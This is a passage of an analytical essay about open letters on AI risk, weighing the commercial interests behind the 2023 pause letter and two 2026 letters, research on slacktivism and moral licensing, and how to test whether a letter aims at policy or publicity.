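In 2023, people who suspected commercial motives mostly pointed to OpenAI's rivals. Spinellis argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a ban on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would stop OpenAI while other companies caught up, including many that employed signatories. Tegmark told Reuters that it was "quite hilarious" to suggest the letter was Elon Musk's attempt to slow the competition, and said that Musk had no role in drafting it. But Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute, and he announced a rival AI company, xAI, that July.

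The letters of July 2026 are a better test, because companies signed one and employees signed the other.

| | *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Companies and other organisations | Employees of frontier AI companies, as individuals |
| Main danger | A few providers control AI | Automated research moves too fast for anyone to understand or control |
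| Possible gain for the companies | More customers for chips, cloud services and software | Rules that large companies can afford and small rivals cannot |
| Possible loss for the companies | Rivals can copy and adapt any models they release | Later releases and less revenue |

The interests behind the open-weights letter are fairly easy to see. The text that Microsoft and Nvidia promoted says open weights create competition in chips, cloud services and applications, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who runs a model. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first 25 signatories. All three sell access to closed models. But OpenAI and Google later signed, so a company's main business is only a rough guide to what it will support.

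Meta was one of the first 25. Four days later, Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and commented that AI was "progressing at a rate that our society might not be ready for". The combination may suit Meta, which gets credit for openness and employs a scientist who publicly voices concern, without committing the company to any slowdown.

Tim Scott thinks the dispute between the two letters matters less than what they have in common. Scott argues that the open-weights letter would spread AI through the economy, while *Pacing the Frontier* would let a small group of companies help write the rules for the most powerful systems. The result would be a two-tier arrangement that leaves ownership where it is. Scott thinks this requires only that both groups take private ownership and continued development for granted, not that they secretly agree.

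Scott points out that downloading a model doesn't give anyone a share in the data centres needed to build one. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the markets for advanced chips or cloud computing, and all four signed the open-weights letter. He raises three questions about *Pacing the Frontier*: who would decide when to slow down, what would trigger the decision, and how to stop large companies from writing rules that only they can afford to follow. He also notes that neither letter includes any demands on behalf of the workers who label data and filter traumatic material.

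The questions about who decides are the best part of his argument, because the employees' letter doesn't answer them. His complaint about omissions is weaker, since a letter about one problem usually leaves out many others, and almost any short appeal about AI would fail to challenge private ownership. He also says that both letters treat AI's advance as inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with a request for tools to slow it.

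Scott accepts that many signatories may sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe. Robert O'Callahan, the Google engineer who vouched for the signatories he knows, suspects that people look for ulterior motives partly out of fear, because it would be disturbing if the signatories really believed things were so serious. "Well, we do and it is disturbing", he writes.

O'Callahan is probably right about his colleagues, but their sincerity doesn't determine whose interests the letter serves. Suppose that 100 employees of an AI company sincerely want AI to be safer. Fifty of them favour an expensive licensing system, which would keep out smaller rivals, and fifty want the government to take over the largest data centres. If each group writes a letter and the company endorses only the one on licensing, newspapers will probably give that letter more coverage. The company will then have helped to choose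 which opinion the public hears, even though everyone who signed was sincere.

Companies can also influence which opinions their employees hold. They hire people who want to build AI, and employees who come to think that nobody should build it tend to leave. Those who remain may sincerely hold views that their employer finds acceptable. But a claim that suits a company can still be true, so critics who find a commercial interest still have to consider whether the danger is real.

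One way to test a company's commitment is to ask for something that would cost it money. On the day Dario Amodei published his appeal for a slowdown, Gold (2026) wrote in *An open letter to Dario* that he believed Amodei was sincere, and therefore asked him to support a different law. It would require companies to publish the weights of any model they offered to the public, so Anthropic would have to give away its best commercial product.

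The cost would be high, but Amodei has another reason to refuse. According to Willison, he worries that people will use AI models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and nobody can recall published weights. A fairer test would cost Anthropic money without increasing the dangers Amodei warns about. For example, he could delay a profitable model until outside evaluators were satisfied.

### Signing instead of doing something harder

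"Slacktivism" is a mocking name for support that takes little effort and achieves almost nothing. In 2013, UNICEF ran an advertisement promising to vaccinate zero children against polio for every like on Facebook. Its point was only that likes don't pay for vaccines. Critics of slacktivism often make the stronger claim that a small gesture makes people less willing to do more.

The best-known evidence comes from *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), by Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza. In one version of their experiment, some people received a pin to wear on their coat, where everyone could see it, while others received one in a small envelope. The researchers then asked for a donation. They found that people helped more after a private show of support than after a public one. They argued that wearing the pin had already made people look good to others, whereas accepting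 it privately reminded them of their own values.

An open letter is a public show of support, much like the pin on the coat. The 2014 studies suggest that private support leads to more help than public support, which may be bad news for organisers, but they don't suggest that public support is worse than none. Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues (2022) point out in *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* that in two of those studies, people who had shown support did not differ significantly from people who had not been asked for any.

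Moussaoui and colleagues also describe conflicting studies. In one, people who had posted a comment on a website were less willing to join an offline action than people who had only looked at the site. In another, people who shared a charity video publicly on Facebook became more willing to volunteer.

The researchers thought people's motives might explain the difference, and ran three experiments about blood donation. Participants first imagined either helping an old person or trying to impress someone at a job interview. Some then did a small favour for the cause, and the researchers compared them with people who had not.

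| Experiment | People | Small favour | What the researchers measured | After imagining helping | After imagining impressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 184 | Accept a badge | Volunteering for a campaign | More volunteered | No clear difference |
| 2 | 145 | Write a slogan | Intention to give blood | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| 3 | 154 | Write a slogan | Reported blood donation | No clear difference | Fewer donated |

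In the first experiment, accepting a badge roughly quadrupled the odds of volunteering among people who had thought about helping, though 68% of those who accepted one later said they had never worn it. In the third experiment, writing a slogan cut the odds of donating by about 90% among people who had thought about impressing others, but the plausible reduction ranged from 7% to 99%. When the researchers combined all three experiments, neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

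Psychologists have studied a related idea, moral licensing, in which people who have done something good then allow themselves to behave worse. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for journals' preference for positive results, they found a moderate effect (about half a standard deviation) when other people were watching and no effect when nobody was. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* made similar corrections to an earlier set of studies. One method reduced the average effect to roughly zero, and another reduced it to a small one.

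These findings give organisers some reason to worry, since signatures on an open letter are public. They also suggest comparing the named and anonymous signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, which nobody seems to have done. If public signing replaces harder work, anonymous signatories should later have done more than named ones with similar jobs and opinions. But they might instead have done less, because people who fear their employer would avoid other risks too.

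But these experiments involved students and paid volunteers, most of whom probably had little connection to the cause. Many signatories of AI letters already work on AI safety or advise governments, and signing is unlikely to have made them feel they had done enough. *Counter-Discourse Activism on Social Media* describes research by Christensen which found that, outside the laboratory, people who take part in politics online are slightly more likely to take part offline as well. This may be only because people who care about politics do more of both, but it is the opposite of what the slacktivism theory predicts.

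An engineer who signs a letter might otherwise have questioned a manager, refused a project or spoken to a legislator, or she might have done nothing. An organiser could test whether signing replaces other action by asking a random half of a group of supporters to sign, then inviting everyone in the group to help prepare evidence for a public hearing.

### How to recognise a letter that is only publicity

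The writer Josh Bernoff called the pause letter "purely symbolic". He thought it only drew attention to an important issue, partly because it so often called for steps without specifying who should take them. He expected no action until AI caused a real disaster. This was too pessimistic, since the EU adopted its AI Act without one. But he was right that incidents can move politicians quickly, as the bills that followed the Hugging Face breach showed.

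Publicity can be the first step towards a policy, because officials rarely act on a problem they have never heard of. Bernoff's criticism treats publicity and policy as alternatives, which they become when organisers have to choose between them. Staff who spend a month giving interviews can't spend it drafting a law, and vague wording of the kind Dave Karpf criticised attracts signatories but gives officials little to act on.

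A letter's failure to change policy is poor evidence that it was only publicity, because serious campaigns fail too. What the organisers and signatories do after the headlines is better evidence. If they wanted a policy, some of them should be answering officials' questions, testifying or turning the demand into a proposal. The pause letter passes this test, since the institute published policy recommendations about two weeks after the letter came out and Gary Marcus testified to the Senate in May. The *Statement on AI Risk* contained no proposal, so it depended even more on what its signatories did next.

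The signatories of the open-weights letter asked for specific policies that many of them would profit from. The letter is therefore good evidence that open letters serve companies, but poor evidence that they are only publicity. Critics often make both claims together, although a company that expects to profit from a policy has good reason to want it adopted as well as publicized.

The most damaging evidence would be that the signatories' employers lobbied against what the letter asked for. Employees could then be sincere while their company enjoyed a reputation for caution and worked to prevent real limits. OpenAI's public position is consistent with this but doesn't show that it is happening. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* reproduces a reporter's notes on Sam Altman's visit to Congress after *Pacing the Frontier* came out. Altman called the employees' petition "very important" but was not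 there to discuss specific bills. He was open to mandatory testing before release but said the "right version matters a lot".

That is a sensible thing to say about any law, but a company that planned to oppose every version would say it too. Its comments on draft bills and what its lobbyists tell officials, much of which is private, should show whether it would support any version. Employees who signed the letter could ask their companies to publish both.
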